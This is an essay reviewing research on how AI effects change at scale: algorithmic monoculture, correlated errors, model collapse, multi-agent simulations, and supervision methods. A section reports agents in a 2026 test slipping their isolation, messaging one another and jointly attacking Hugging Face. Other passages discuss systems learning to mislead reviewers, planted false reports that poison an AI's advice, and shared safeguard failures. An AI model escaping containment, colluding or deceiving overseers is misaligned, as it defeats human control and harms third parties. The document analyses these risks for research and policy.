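*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

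To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space. They took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. For papers that used AI, this distance was typically 4.63% smaller. They attribute the difference mainly to data, because AI methods work best on topics with plenty of data.

This is a comparison of AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Even if they all covered one topic, the range of research would barely change unless they drew scientists away from other topics. Most of them also used older methods, such as image-recognition networks trained for a particular task, so they are weak evidence about scientists who all consult the same few chatbots.

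Recent whole-population records show little narrowing so far. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the decline began years before ChatGPT. In biology and medicine it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but many papers now contain the same standard statements about licences and authors' contributions. Most of the extra drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) found that scientists worked across more fields after 2022.

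These records cover the right population but have no control group, and many papers from 2025 report projects that began before scientists had good language models. Laboratory studies can't answer the question either, because choosing a research topic takes months and depends on funding and colleagues. Convergence is easier to see in chess, where players make the same kind of choice repeatedly. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved, but openings across the platform became less varied.

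Research could lose more variety if AI also chose the questions. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas, each based on five recent papers. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same research area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between two human papers. Comparing only ideas from different models raised the AI figure to 0.570, about a third of the way to the human one. Four of the models were fairly small, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the largest gap from the human papers.

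### A better algorithm and worse hires

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can make worse hires after they all adopt a more accurate algorithm. Suppose two firms each hire one person from several hundred applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm's recruiters rank that person first half the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters. An algorithm does so 70% of the time but gives both firms the same ranking. When the recruiters or the algorithm don't rank that person first, they rank them too low to be hired. The firms choose in random order, and a firm whose first choice is taken hires someone ordinary. One of the firms therefore hires the outstanding applicant 75% of the time when both rely on recruiters, but 70% of the time when both use the algorithm.

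| Who ranks the applicants | Firm A gets the outstanding applicant | Firm B gets the outstanding applicant | Either firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters at both firms | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Algorithm at A, recruiters at B | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Algorithm at both firms | 35% | 35% | 70% |

If only A uses the algorithm, its chance rises from 37.5% to 52.5%. B then has a 32.5% chance if it keeps its recruiters and 35% if it switches too, so it does better by switching. Both firms end up below the 37.5% they started with, yet neither would gain by going back to its recruiters while the other kept the algorithm. Their chances fall because, when they share an algorithm, one firm can no longer find the person the other missed.

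The result depends on the algorithm's accuracy. B would keep its recruiters if the algorithm found the outstanding applicant less than 67% of the time, and both firms would be better off than at the start if it did so more than 75% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under fairly general assumptions about ranking errors, that some level of accuracy is harmful however good the recruiters are. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg extended the analysis to large markets in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. They too found that firms hire less suitable people when they share an algorithm, but that more applicants get their first choice of employer, because anyone the algorithm favours can choose among many offers.

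### Applicants whom every firm rejects

Two firms that buy different models may still share many of their errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong answers would produce a match 33% of the time. Part of the excess may come from the questions, since some wrong answers tempt people too. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so switching between leading suppliers may do little to reduce the errors a firm shares with others.

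For applicants, how much the firms' errors overlap matters more than the average error rate. Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to the same five firms, and each firm wrongly rejects 20% of them.

- If the errors are independent, the chance of five rejections is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so probably nobody is rejected everywhere.
- If all five firms use one model that always gives the same verdict, 200 people are rejected everywhere.
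- If the firms use different models, but all of those models misread the same 100 CVs, at least 100 people are rejected everywhere.

Each firm would measure the same 20% error rate in all three cases, so finding the difference requires comparing decisions about the same person across firms. Connor Toups and colleagues did this for commercial AI systems in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), using 11 text, image and speech classification datasets with known answers. They found that all the systems tended to fail on some of the same cases, and that improvements to individual systems rarely helped with those cases.

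Researchers can measure shared errors without human participants by giving the same CVs to many models. Kim and colleagues also simulated a hiring market, and the results fitted the theory of monoculture. But real firms set different requirements and often have people check the results, which may make their decisions less alike. To count the suitable people who are actually rejected everywhere, researchers would need records linked across employers, and employers have little reason to share them.

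### The CrowdStrike outage

A failure in shared software is easier to see. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

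A small trial could have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's update, because the update crashed a computer regardless of how many others received it. The company afterwards began releasing such updates in stages. A trial could not, however, have shown the harm from so many organisations failing together. If one of a city's ten hospitals loses its computers, ambulances can go to the other nine, but if all ten lose them at once, patients have nowhere else to go. This is true even if each hospital has no more downtime over the years than it would with separate suppliers.

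The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites more recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of the same danger, and warns that AI is making firms more dependent on the same providers. To estimate this risk, regulators need to know which firms rely on which providers, directly or through other suppliers, and no single firm's records contain that information.

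### Models that learn from other models

Text that people produce with AI can end up in the training data of later models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a possible result, a step-by-step process called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024).

1. A model learns from human text but represents rare words and facts poorly, because it has seen few examples.
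2. When the model writes text, those rare items appear even less often, or not at all.
3. The next model trains on this output and can't recover anything that is missing from it.
4. Repeating the process removes more of the rare material and eventually distorts common material too.

Suppose 1% of documents contain a certain dialect word, and each model trains on 100 documents written by the previous one. Even if the first model reproduces the word's frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of its 100 documents contains the word, in which case it disappears permanently. With a million documents, chance alone would take an enormous number of generations to remove it. But models can also make common phrases more common, however much text they produce. If two phrases start at 60% and 40%, and each model squares the odds in favour of the more common one, its share rises to 69%, 84%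 and 96% over three generations.

In their main language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval churches with a list of jackrabbits. When they kept 10% of the original data in each round, performance got only slightly worse.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this the centre of their reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They argued that new text is normally added to the old rather than replacing it. In their mathematical model, each generation produces a batch of data of the same size, with some new random error. If each batch replaces the last, these errors add up, so the expected squared error after n generations is n times the original. If the batches accumulate, the newest is only 1/n of the data. Its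 random error moves the model by 1/n as much and adds only 1/n² to the squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Tests on small models for text, molecules and images showed the same contrast between replacing data and accumulating it.

The last column of this table shows what the same mathematical model implies if every batch came from people.

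| Generations | AI data replace the old | AI data accumulate | Human data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Keeping the original data prevents runaway error but doesn't make AI text as useful as new human text. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues show that even a small fixed share of AI data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues studied a case in which data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed amount. Error rose more than when models trained on all the accumulated data, then appeared to level off.

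In 2026, the dispute is largely about what counts as collapse and which conditions are realistic. Keeping old data is a convincing safeguard against collapse in the sense of models getting worse without limit. The danger remains if collapse means losing rare material or improving less than human data would allow. The Bank of England noted in November 2026 that the most advanced models were still becoming more capable, which is evidence against a general collapse. This is weak evidence about rare dialects or obscure facts, which capability tests may not cover. Developers also filter their data and can check some AI output independently, for example by running code, so their models don't simply copy earlier ones.

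Researchers can reproduce the whole training loop in a laboratory, but to measure how much of the world's new text comes from AI, and how much of that text developers train on, they need records of what people publish and what developers use. In published scientific papers, Bekkerman and colleagues found that 796 of 14,484 common words rose significantly in use after 2022, and language models favour many of them. "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023 and peaked in 2024. Its use fell sharply in 2025, probably because developers updated their models and authors learned to avoid the word.

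## Simulations and incidents with large numbers of AI agents

The supply of towns, markets and money limits trials on people, but researchers can make a simulated population as large as their computers allow. In an agent simulation, each member of the population is a program, called an agent, that receives information and makes a decision, and the agents' decisions affect one another. Researchers can create 10 copies of an agent or 100,000, treat all of them or none, and rerun the same history with one thing changed. They can therefore observe Y(1, 1), the outcome at full deployment, which they cannot observe in a pilot.

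In older simulations, the agents follow rules that the researchers write. In many recent ones, each agent is a language model that reads a description of its situation and replies with a decision. These agents can represent people or AI systems that might be deployed, and a simulation can be a reasonable guide to one of these but not the other.

### AI investors and a run on a fund

In a run on an investment fund, investors who leave early are paid in full, and those who stay bear the cost of selling assets in a hurry. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, replaces the investors in a standard model of such runs with AI agents.

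The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them never sell, and the other 30 choose between redeeming their share now and staying. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it sells them at a discount. If W investors redeem, each one who stays later receives

(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ,

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fundamentals, or how well the fund's investments are doing. The fraction shows how much of each remaining share is left after the sales. With θ at 0.6, the choice looks like this.

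| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

An investor who expects more than 20 others to redeem should redeem too, so a run can happen because people expect one. If θ is below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do. If it is above about 0.76, staying is better even if all 29 others redeem. Between those levels, theory allows either a full run or no run.

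The first kind of agent used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied. Each agent keeps a score for staying and another for redeeming at each level of fundamentals. After every round it updates the score of whichever action it took:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × payoff.

It usually takes the action with the higher score but sometimes picks at random, which lets it learn the other action's reward. These random picks become rarer over 500,000 rounds of training.

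When payoffs were predictable, the agents coordinated well. All 30 redeemed when θ was below about 0.56, and all stayed when it was higher. The researchers then added default risk by having the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a certain 2θ. The average return was the same, so investors who care only about averages should behave as before. But the Q-learning agents now ran on the fund whenever θ was below about 0.85, which is well into the range where staying is the better choice whatever the others do. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, makes the stronger claim that all of them redeem even when fundamentals are strong.

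#### The hot stove effect

The runs come from a flaw in how the agents gather evidence. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6, so an agent with enough experience has a score of around 1.6 for staying and 1 for redeeming. Each default cuts the score for staying by a tenth, so five in a row would bring it down to 0.94, below the score for redeeming. The chance that any five given rounds all end in default is only 1 in 3,125, but such a streak is almost certain to occur over many thousands of rounds.

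The agent then starts redeeming, earns 1 every time, and no longer learns what staying would have paid. If its score for staying had been too high, it would have kept staying and soon corrected the mistake, so only a score that is too low lasts. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

Other investors make the error worse because a default hits everyone who stayed, so their scores fall together. Once the other 29 have left, staying at θ = 0.8 pays only 1.05 on average, and a single default is enough to make leaving look better.

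Still, a lone agent could make the same mistake, because the five defaults don't involve other agents. Anand and colleagues report results for a lone investor only in the version without default risk, where it chose more or less correctly. Their results therefore don't show how much of the run depends on having 30 investors, and I suspect a test of one agent would have caught a good part of the problem. The test would have had to be long, because at θ = 0.8 the agents first learned to stay and only later drifted back to redeeming. An evaluator who stopped early would have approved all of them. The agents that gave most weight to recent payoffs drifted soonest, and the slowest learners had still not drifted when training ended.

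The runs also depended on the size of the losses. When a default paid 0.75 instead of nothing, and the researchers lowered the good payoff to keep the average the same, agents no longer ran at levels where staying was clearly better. When the fund could run out of cash before paying everyone who wanted to leave, the runs extended to a θ of about 0.95. Anand and colleagues also argue that agents would learn the true average if they never stopped experimenting, but experiments cost money, so the researchers gradually phased out the random picks.

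#### Identical copies that disagree

The second kind of agent was R1, a DeepSeek language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The 30 investors were separate copies of R1. Each received the same prompt, which included the payoff formula, and decided once without practice. Default risk barely affected their decisions because they calculated the average payoff. They all redeemed when θ was low and all stayed when it was high. Their arithmetic was very good. At θ = 0.6, for example, they correctly calculated that the break-even number of redemptions was 20.

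At intermediate levels, the copies split. Some stayed because they expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone, while others redeemed because they assumed the worst or expected the rest to choose at random. The copies disagreed because the prompt gave them no reason to prefer one guess about the others to another, although users of the same model often share its mistakes. A test of a single copy would have produced a sensible answer without showing that another copy might give the opposite one.

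The copies reasoned alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true value. Each copy expected the others to redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff. In one run with θ at 0.55, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed only because their estimates differed.

These results come from one language model and depend partly on the prompt's wording. Fewer copies of the model redeemed when the researchers removed all mention of funds and investors.

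### Conventions and biases that a first answer doesn't reveal

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a simpler game. A simulation repeatedly pairs up 24 language-model agents at random, and each agent in a pair picks a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five rounds, and nobody tells them they belong to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of 200 agents also agreed about as quickly.

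The groups preferred some letters to others even when individual agents did not. With only Q and M on the list, the model Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first round, which is indistinguishable from chance over 10,000 trials. By the third round, an agent's chance of choosing M was 56.3% because of how agents responded to two failures in a row.

- An agent that had just played Q against a partner's M, after failing the other way round, switched to M 85% of the time.
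- An agent in the mirror-image position, having just played M against a partner's Q, switched to Q only 45% of the time.

This small asymmetry makes M slightly more common, so agents who play M match more often, keep playing it, and spread it further.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test groups of agents as well as single ones. That seems right, although each agent had the asymmetry from the start, and a tester could find it by giving one agent a made-up history of two failures. With five remembered rounds and ten letters, there are far too many possible histories to try them all, and running a group is a convenient way to find out which ones occur.

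The researchers also added to settled groups a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. The share needed to convert a group ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. In some Llama 3.1 groups, the agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed minority.

Group size can also change the outcome. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority in groups of 20 to 500, using three models. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own leanings mattered less. Larger groups were therefore probably at least as easy to push into a bad consensus as groups of 50. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that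 some risks may appear only at intermediate sizes. If so, even a test at full size would miss some risks, because a system passes through smaller sizes as it grows.

### Predicting which mechanisms survive growth

Running thousands of language-model agents is expensive, so it would help to know in advance what will change. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, propose a way to work this out from small tests. In its simplest form, the effect of a mechanism in a population of N agents is

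E(N) = q(N) × Δ(N),

where q is the share of decisions that the mechanism reaches and Δ is how much it changes a decision when it does. If several mechanisms operate, their effects add up, apart from any interactions between them. Researchers can often calculate q from the simulation's code and measure Δ by asking one agent at a time.

In Wu and Xiao's simulation, an agent that had been cheated told four others, who could then punish the cheat by refusing to help. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of relevant decisions this gossip reached fell from 75% to 1.3%. If hearing the gossip lowered the chance of helping by 50 percentage points, the average reduction would shrink from 37.5 points to less than one, even though each agent who heard it reacted as before. When the researchers replaced private gossip with a public record, about 93% of decisions were informed at every population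 size, and the punishment remained effective.

They also predicted that the population at which gossip fails would be proportional to the number of agents each message reaches multiplied by the number of rounds those agents remember it. Gossip should therefore fail at the same population whether messages reach four agents and last ten rounds or reach eight and last five. A first experiment contradicted this, possibly because agents had limited memories and new reports pushed out old ones. A second experiment, with unlimited memory and a different definition of failure, closely matched the prediction.

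When partners were random, cooperation based on returning favours collapsed as the population grew from 20 to 40 agents, because the same two agents rarely met again. When agents dealt only with fixed neighbours, a stable minority kept cooperating in populations from 10 to 100,000.

All the very large populations in this research consisted of agents with fixed rules. Wu and Xiao ran their language-model society at only two sizes. With 8 agents, gossip led to ten punishments, some of which set off others, but with 64 agents it affected none of 945 decisions. A developer who tested only the group of eight and expected the members of the larger group to keep one another honest would have been wrong.

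When researchers told the language models that five participants had reported a partner, the models responded to the number of reports, and the researchers detected no difference in their responses between a stated population of 40 and one of 1,000. Population size did matter when the message also gave the percentage. Adding one phrase to a prompt can therefore change whether a small test predicts what happens in a large population.

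The method's record so far is mixed. It correctly predicted all 20 values from another group's software, but that software has no randomness, so the test mainly checked the algebra. For another published model, it predicted failure at less than half the population at which failure actually occurs. A prediction that one language model would ignore population size failed completely. Wu and Xiao recorded their predictions before running the tests, but only internally, so outsiders cannot verify this.

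### Whether the agents resemble anyone

Language models' training data includes the social science that these simulations draw on. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents in the letter game may simply be reproducing what that data says about such games. They described the game to 14 models. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave playing the same letter again as the best move after a match, and many predicted that the players would end up agreeing. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the game's rules make agreement likely, since a match makes players more likely to choose the same letter later.

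In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population, and the models always said one opponent. If agents kept their first successful letter, as the models recommended, a large group could not agree, because different pairs start with different letters. A memorised script also can't easily explain why a committed minority can change the group's choice, or why different models favour different letters. I find the reply convincing about the collective biases but less so about agreement itself, because anyone who knew the literature would expect the agents to agree.

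This objection is serious if the agents represent people, because most people have not read thousands of papers on game theory. Some people do know the subject, and Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students play such games differently from others. If the agents represent AI systems built on the same models, those systems were trained on the same papers, so their knowledge belongs in the simulation. Even then, it matters whether real systems would have similar prompts, histories and tools. For example, a deployed trading agent would not usually be given the payoff formula.

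Few of these simulations have been checked against how real people behave. Anand and colleagues compared their agents with economic theory, not with real investors. Flint Ashery and colleagues could compare theirs with laboratory experiments on people, in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention. Among AI agents, the minority needed ranged from 2% to 67%, which suggests that they are a poor guide to the human figure. Wu and Xiao cite evidence that language models can predict the average results of survey experiments, but also research in which reported group effects vanished or reversed once researchers enforced basic standards of validity. Results may also change over time. In Wu and Xiao's tests, the share of agents who helped a stranger rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name had not changed.

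### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to exchange messages. The accident involved more interacting language-model agents than any of the experiments described above.

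Communication between agents can make an attack much larger, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack, and an agent that learns of an attack has a 50% chance of joining it. If 1,200 agents are isolated, about one of them attacks on average. If they can all read one another's messages, there is a 70% chance that at least one starts an attack, and then about 600 take part. Testing agents one at a time, however often, would measure the chance of starting an attack but not the chance of joining one. A tester could estimate the chance of joining by showing one agent a made-up message from another, but would have little reason to do so if the agents were not supposed to be able to communicate.

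The count of 700 doesn't show how many agents would have attacked without hearing from the others. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test with communication blocked. The incident was also a single event in a test environment, and the agents had been given a hacking task, so it is weak evidence of how often agents doing ordinary office work would behave this way.

### What central banks have said

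Central banks' warnings about AI agents go further than the evidence they have published. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, said that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of interacting ones. It also warned that cheap models whose safeguards are easy to remove could help criminals. These warnings are experienced officials' judgements about what might happen, and the committee's headline judgements did not name the incidents or include measurements of AI agents in British markets.

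The market episodes the committee did describe had more familiar causes. Shares in AI-related companies fell sharply after the American midterm elections, and some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. In South Korea, funds that use borrowing to multiply the market's daily gains had to sell as prices dropped, much as British pension funds did in 2022. Both episodes did limited damage to other markets.

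The research on AI investors contains measurements, but only of a simulated fund. The European Central Bank (ECB) published it with a notice that the research does not represent the bank's views. The ECB summary suggests that circuit breakers could help contain runs by AI investors and that investment firms could ask clients how well they understand the AI tools they use, but the simulations included neither measure.

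Anand and colleagues also want regulators to collect data on which kinds of AI investors use and how developers trained them. Regulators would need that information even to build a realistic simulation. The experiments put either 30 Q-learning agents or 30 copies of R1 into the fund, while a real fund might mix both with people in unknown proportions.

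## Judging AI outputs by their results when results depend on scale

Suppose an AI system advises 1,000 farmers who sell in one market. It tells them to give up their usual crop, which earns $300 a tonne, and plant a different one. No agronomist can follow its analysis, so the farmers' association tries the advice on 20 farms, each of which harvests one tonne. When N farmers switch, the new crop sells at $500 − 0.3N a tonne, so each of them gains

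(500 − 0.3N) − 300 = 200 − 0.3N dollars.

| Farmers who switch | Price per tonne | Gain for each | Gain for all who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $494 | +$194 | +$3,880 |
| 333 | $400 | +$100 | +$33,300 |
| 667 | $300 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | $200 | −$100 | −$100,000 |

The association ran the trial correctly, and the 20 farmers each earned $194 more. But if all 1,000 follow the advice, each earns $100 less than before. The farmers do best as a group when a third of them switch. Beyond that, each new grower still gains until about 667 have switched, but the other growers together lose more than the new one gains.

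The AI system has access to the number of farmers it is advising, so it could allow for the falling price and recommend the new crop to only 333 of them. The trial could not show whether it would, because the gain on 20 farms would be $194 whether the system later stopped at 333 farmers or recommended the crop to all of them.

Results at full scale can also be misleading, since farmers who follow good advice can still lose money in a drought. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that a harmful outcome does not by itself show that a system was misaligned (that it deviated from what people intended). He would set the standard in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. Here the standard might be to raise the total income of all 1,000 farmers, which a trial on 20 farms can't measure.

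### Could any limited trial reveal these effects?

If there were many valleys with separate markets, the association could detect the falling price with a two-stage experiment that varied the share of farmers who switched from valley to valley. A different trial could therefore reveal the loss that this one misses. A stronger claim is that some effects would escape any trial short of full deployment, and four kinds of effect might do so.

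The first candidate is an effect that spreads through a single connected system, such as a world market, where treating one part changes all the others. Researchers can't compare a treated system with an untouched one, but they can sometimes calculate the effect. For example, the association needs to know only how much each extra tonne lowers the price, and it might learn from past harvests that the figure is 30 cents.

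The ozone layer is a historical example. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. No trial could have shown this because there is only one ozone layer. Their warning came early enough for the United States to ban most CFC sprays in 1978. But in 1985 British scientists reported that roughly a third of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. The models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surfaces of polar cloud particles. A model can therefore predict the effects of full deployment only as far as its builders have included the right causes.

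Attackers who wait for a large installed base are easier to simulate in a trial, because developers can pay testers as much as a criminal would eventually gain. Rewards work less well when the attack exploits the combined effect of many users' actions. Suppose a dealer plants false price reports where the AI system will read them, so that farmers grow too much of the crop the dealer wants to buy. Misleading 20 farmers lowers the price by $6 a tonne and saves the dealer $120 on their 20 tonnes. Misleading all 1,000 lowers it by $300 a tonne and saves $300,000. With 50 times as many farmers, the attack is worth 2,500 times as much. A tester could show on 20 farms that false reports change the advice, but the developers might reasonably postpone fixing a problem that gains an attacker only $120.

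Effects that build up slowly need a long trial, but the trial can be small if the change happens separately in each user. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, note that some psychological harms linked to chatbots come from a long pattern of use rather than any single answer. They propose tracking such effects with a combination of field tests, attacks by testers and long-term monitoring. But developers replace AI models within months, so the results of a ten-year trial would describe a system that nobody had used for years. Experience with older technology, such as navigation apps, might help, though it may not resemble AI closely.

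Some slow changes also happen only when many people use a system. Suppose the 1,000 farmers used to pay a local agronomist. During the trial she still has 980 clients. If everyone relies on the AI system, she closes her office, and after ten years there may be nobody nearby who could recognise bad advice. Neither a short trial on everyone nor a long trial on a few farms would show this. A simulation could show it if its designers thought to include the agronomist.

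The last candidate is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several things at once. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that layered safeguards protect people only to the extent that the layers fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, all three miss one attack in a million. If a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a weakness that all three share, they all miss about one in 1,000. Separate tests would find the same 1% in both cases. Neumann and Singh (2026) similarly complain in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors who examine the parts of an AI system in isolation overlook how their effects combine. But running the same few thousand attacks through all three safeguards would reveal the shared weakness without any users.

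Shared failures under unusual conditions are harder to find. If 1,000 farmers take the same advice in a dry year, they provide only one observation of how the system handles a dry year. The association could also give the system 50 years of weather records and check its advice for each year. Only conditions with no precedent in the records would remain untested.

| Effect | Best substitute for full deployment | What could still stay hidden |
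|---|---|---|
| Through one connected system | A model of the whole system | Causes that the model leaves out |
| Attackers drawn by size | Rewards that match criminals' gains | Attacks that exploit what users do together |
| Slow accumulation | A long trial, or experience with an older technology | Changes that need both many users and many years |
| Common-cause failure | Joint tests and replays of past events | Shared faults in unprecedented conditions |

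Common-cause failure is the easiest of these effects to detect in limited tests, because investigators can usually identify the shared part and test it. Slow changes in a connected population are the hardest, because observing them directly requires the full population over the full period, and modeling them would require predicting how people and institutions will change over decades.

### Judging the reasoning instead

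If results can mislead, people could instead judge how a system reached its answer. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun defend this approach in *The spectrum* (2022), from the research organisation Ought. They call a system process-based if people understand how it divides a task and supervise each step of its reasoning. Developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole for its final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun cite the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

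They make two arguments for supervising the process. For tasks such as predicting a policy's effects over 30 years, the outcomes arrive too late to learn from. And a capable system trained on outcomes may find ways to make the measurements look good without making the world better.

Process supervision has another advantage for effects of scale: a reviewer can ask from the start what would happen if everyone followed the advice. In the crop example, asking that would be more useful than running a hundred trials on 20 farms. However, reviewers only ask about what occurs to them. In 1980 a careful reviewer might well have approved an ozone calculation that left out the polar clouds.

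The approach also needs reasoning that people can read. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure against this, since optimising a whole system for one measure nearly always improves that measure and often makes the parts harder to interpret. Many developers now train models to write out their reasoning but reward them only for correct final answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test how this training affects the reasoning.

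- Causal importance shows whether the model uses its reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning short at successive points and made the model answer immediately. If the final answer was already just as likely near the start, the reasoning had made little difference.
- Sufficiency shows whether the reasoning points to an answer on its own. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to a second model, once with the original question and once without it. If the second model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

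Training a small model on 40 tasks generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well or better. Reading the reasoning on those tasks would have revealed little about how the model reached its answers.

The result may not carry over to leading systems. The models in the study had at most 7 billion parameters, and many of the tasks apparently didn't require written reasoning. Both measures rose reliably on the tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. One was to train the model on a few good examples of reasoning first, and the other was to reward it for causal importance and sufficiency as well as correct answers, which kept accuracy about the same. Even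 so, sufficient reasoning can omit necessary steps, and reasoning that the model relies on can be too long for anyone to check.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* raises a different objection, to Holden Karnofsky's version of the idea. In his version, people judge each step the AI system proposes, and its training never depends on what happens after it acts. The system might think for five hours out of sight and then propose sending one email. The post argues that people can only hope a readable proposal shows what the system was thinking. It acknowledges that this training would avoid rewarding the system for gaining money or influence in the real world. But it predicts that the system would learn to give explanations that please its reviewers, and eventually to mislead them about things they can't check. It also predicts that such systems would be much less capable because they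 wouldn't learn from the consequences of their actions.

In the crop example, Karnofsky's method would keep the overly favorable $194 figure out of the training data. The reviewers would then have to work out for themselves that prices will fall.

### When mistakes are small enough to correct

People may not need to foresee an effect if they can correct it in time. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano studies this possibility in *Low-stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The farmers' situation could qualify. If the new crop is a bean, they lose $100 each in the first year, the system learns from the harvest, and many of them plant the old crop the following spring.

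Christiano's formal version uses three numbers.

- ρ is the most that any one decision can change the total value of the outcome, assuming the system behaves well afterwards.
- k is the number of decisions that the system makes before it can learn from an earlier one.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is for total loss to grow no faster than ρk√T, where loss is measured against a system that does what people want. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the number of decisions, the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. Standard theory guarantees this only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, but Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

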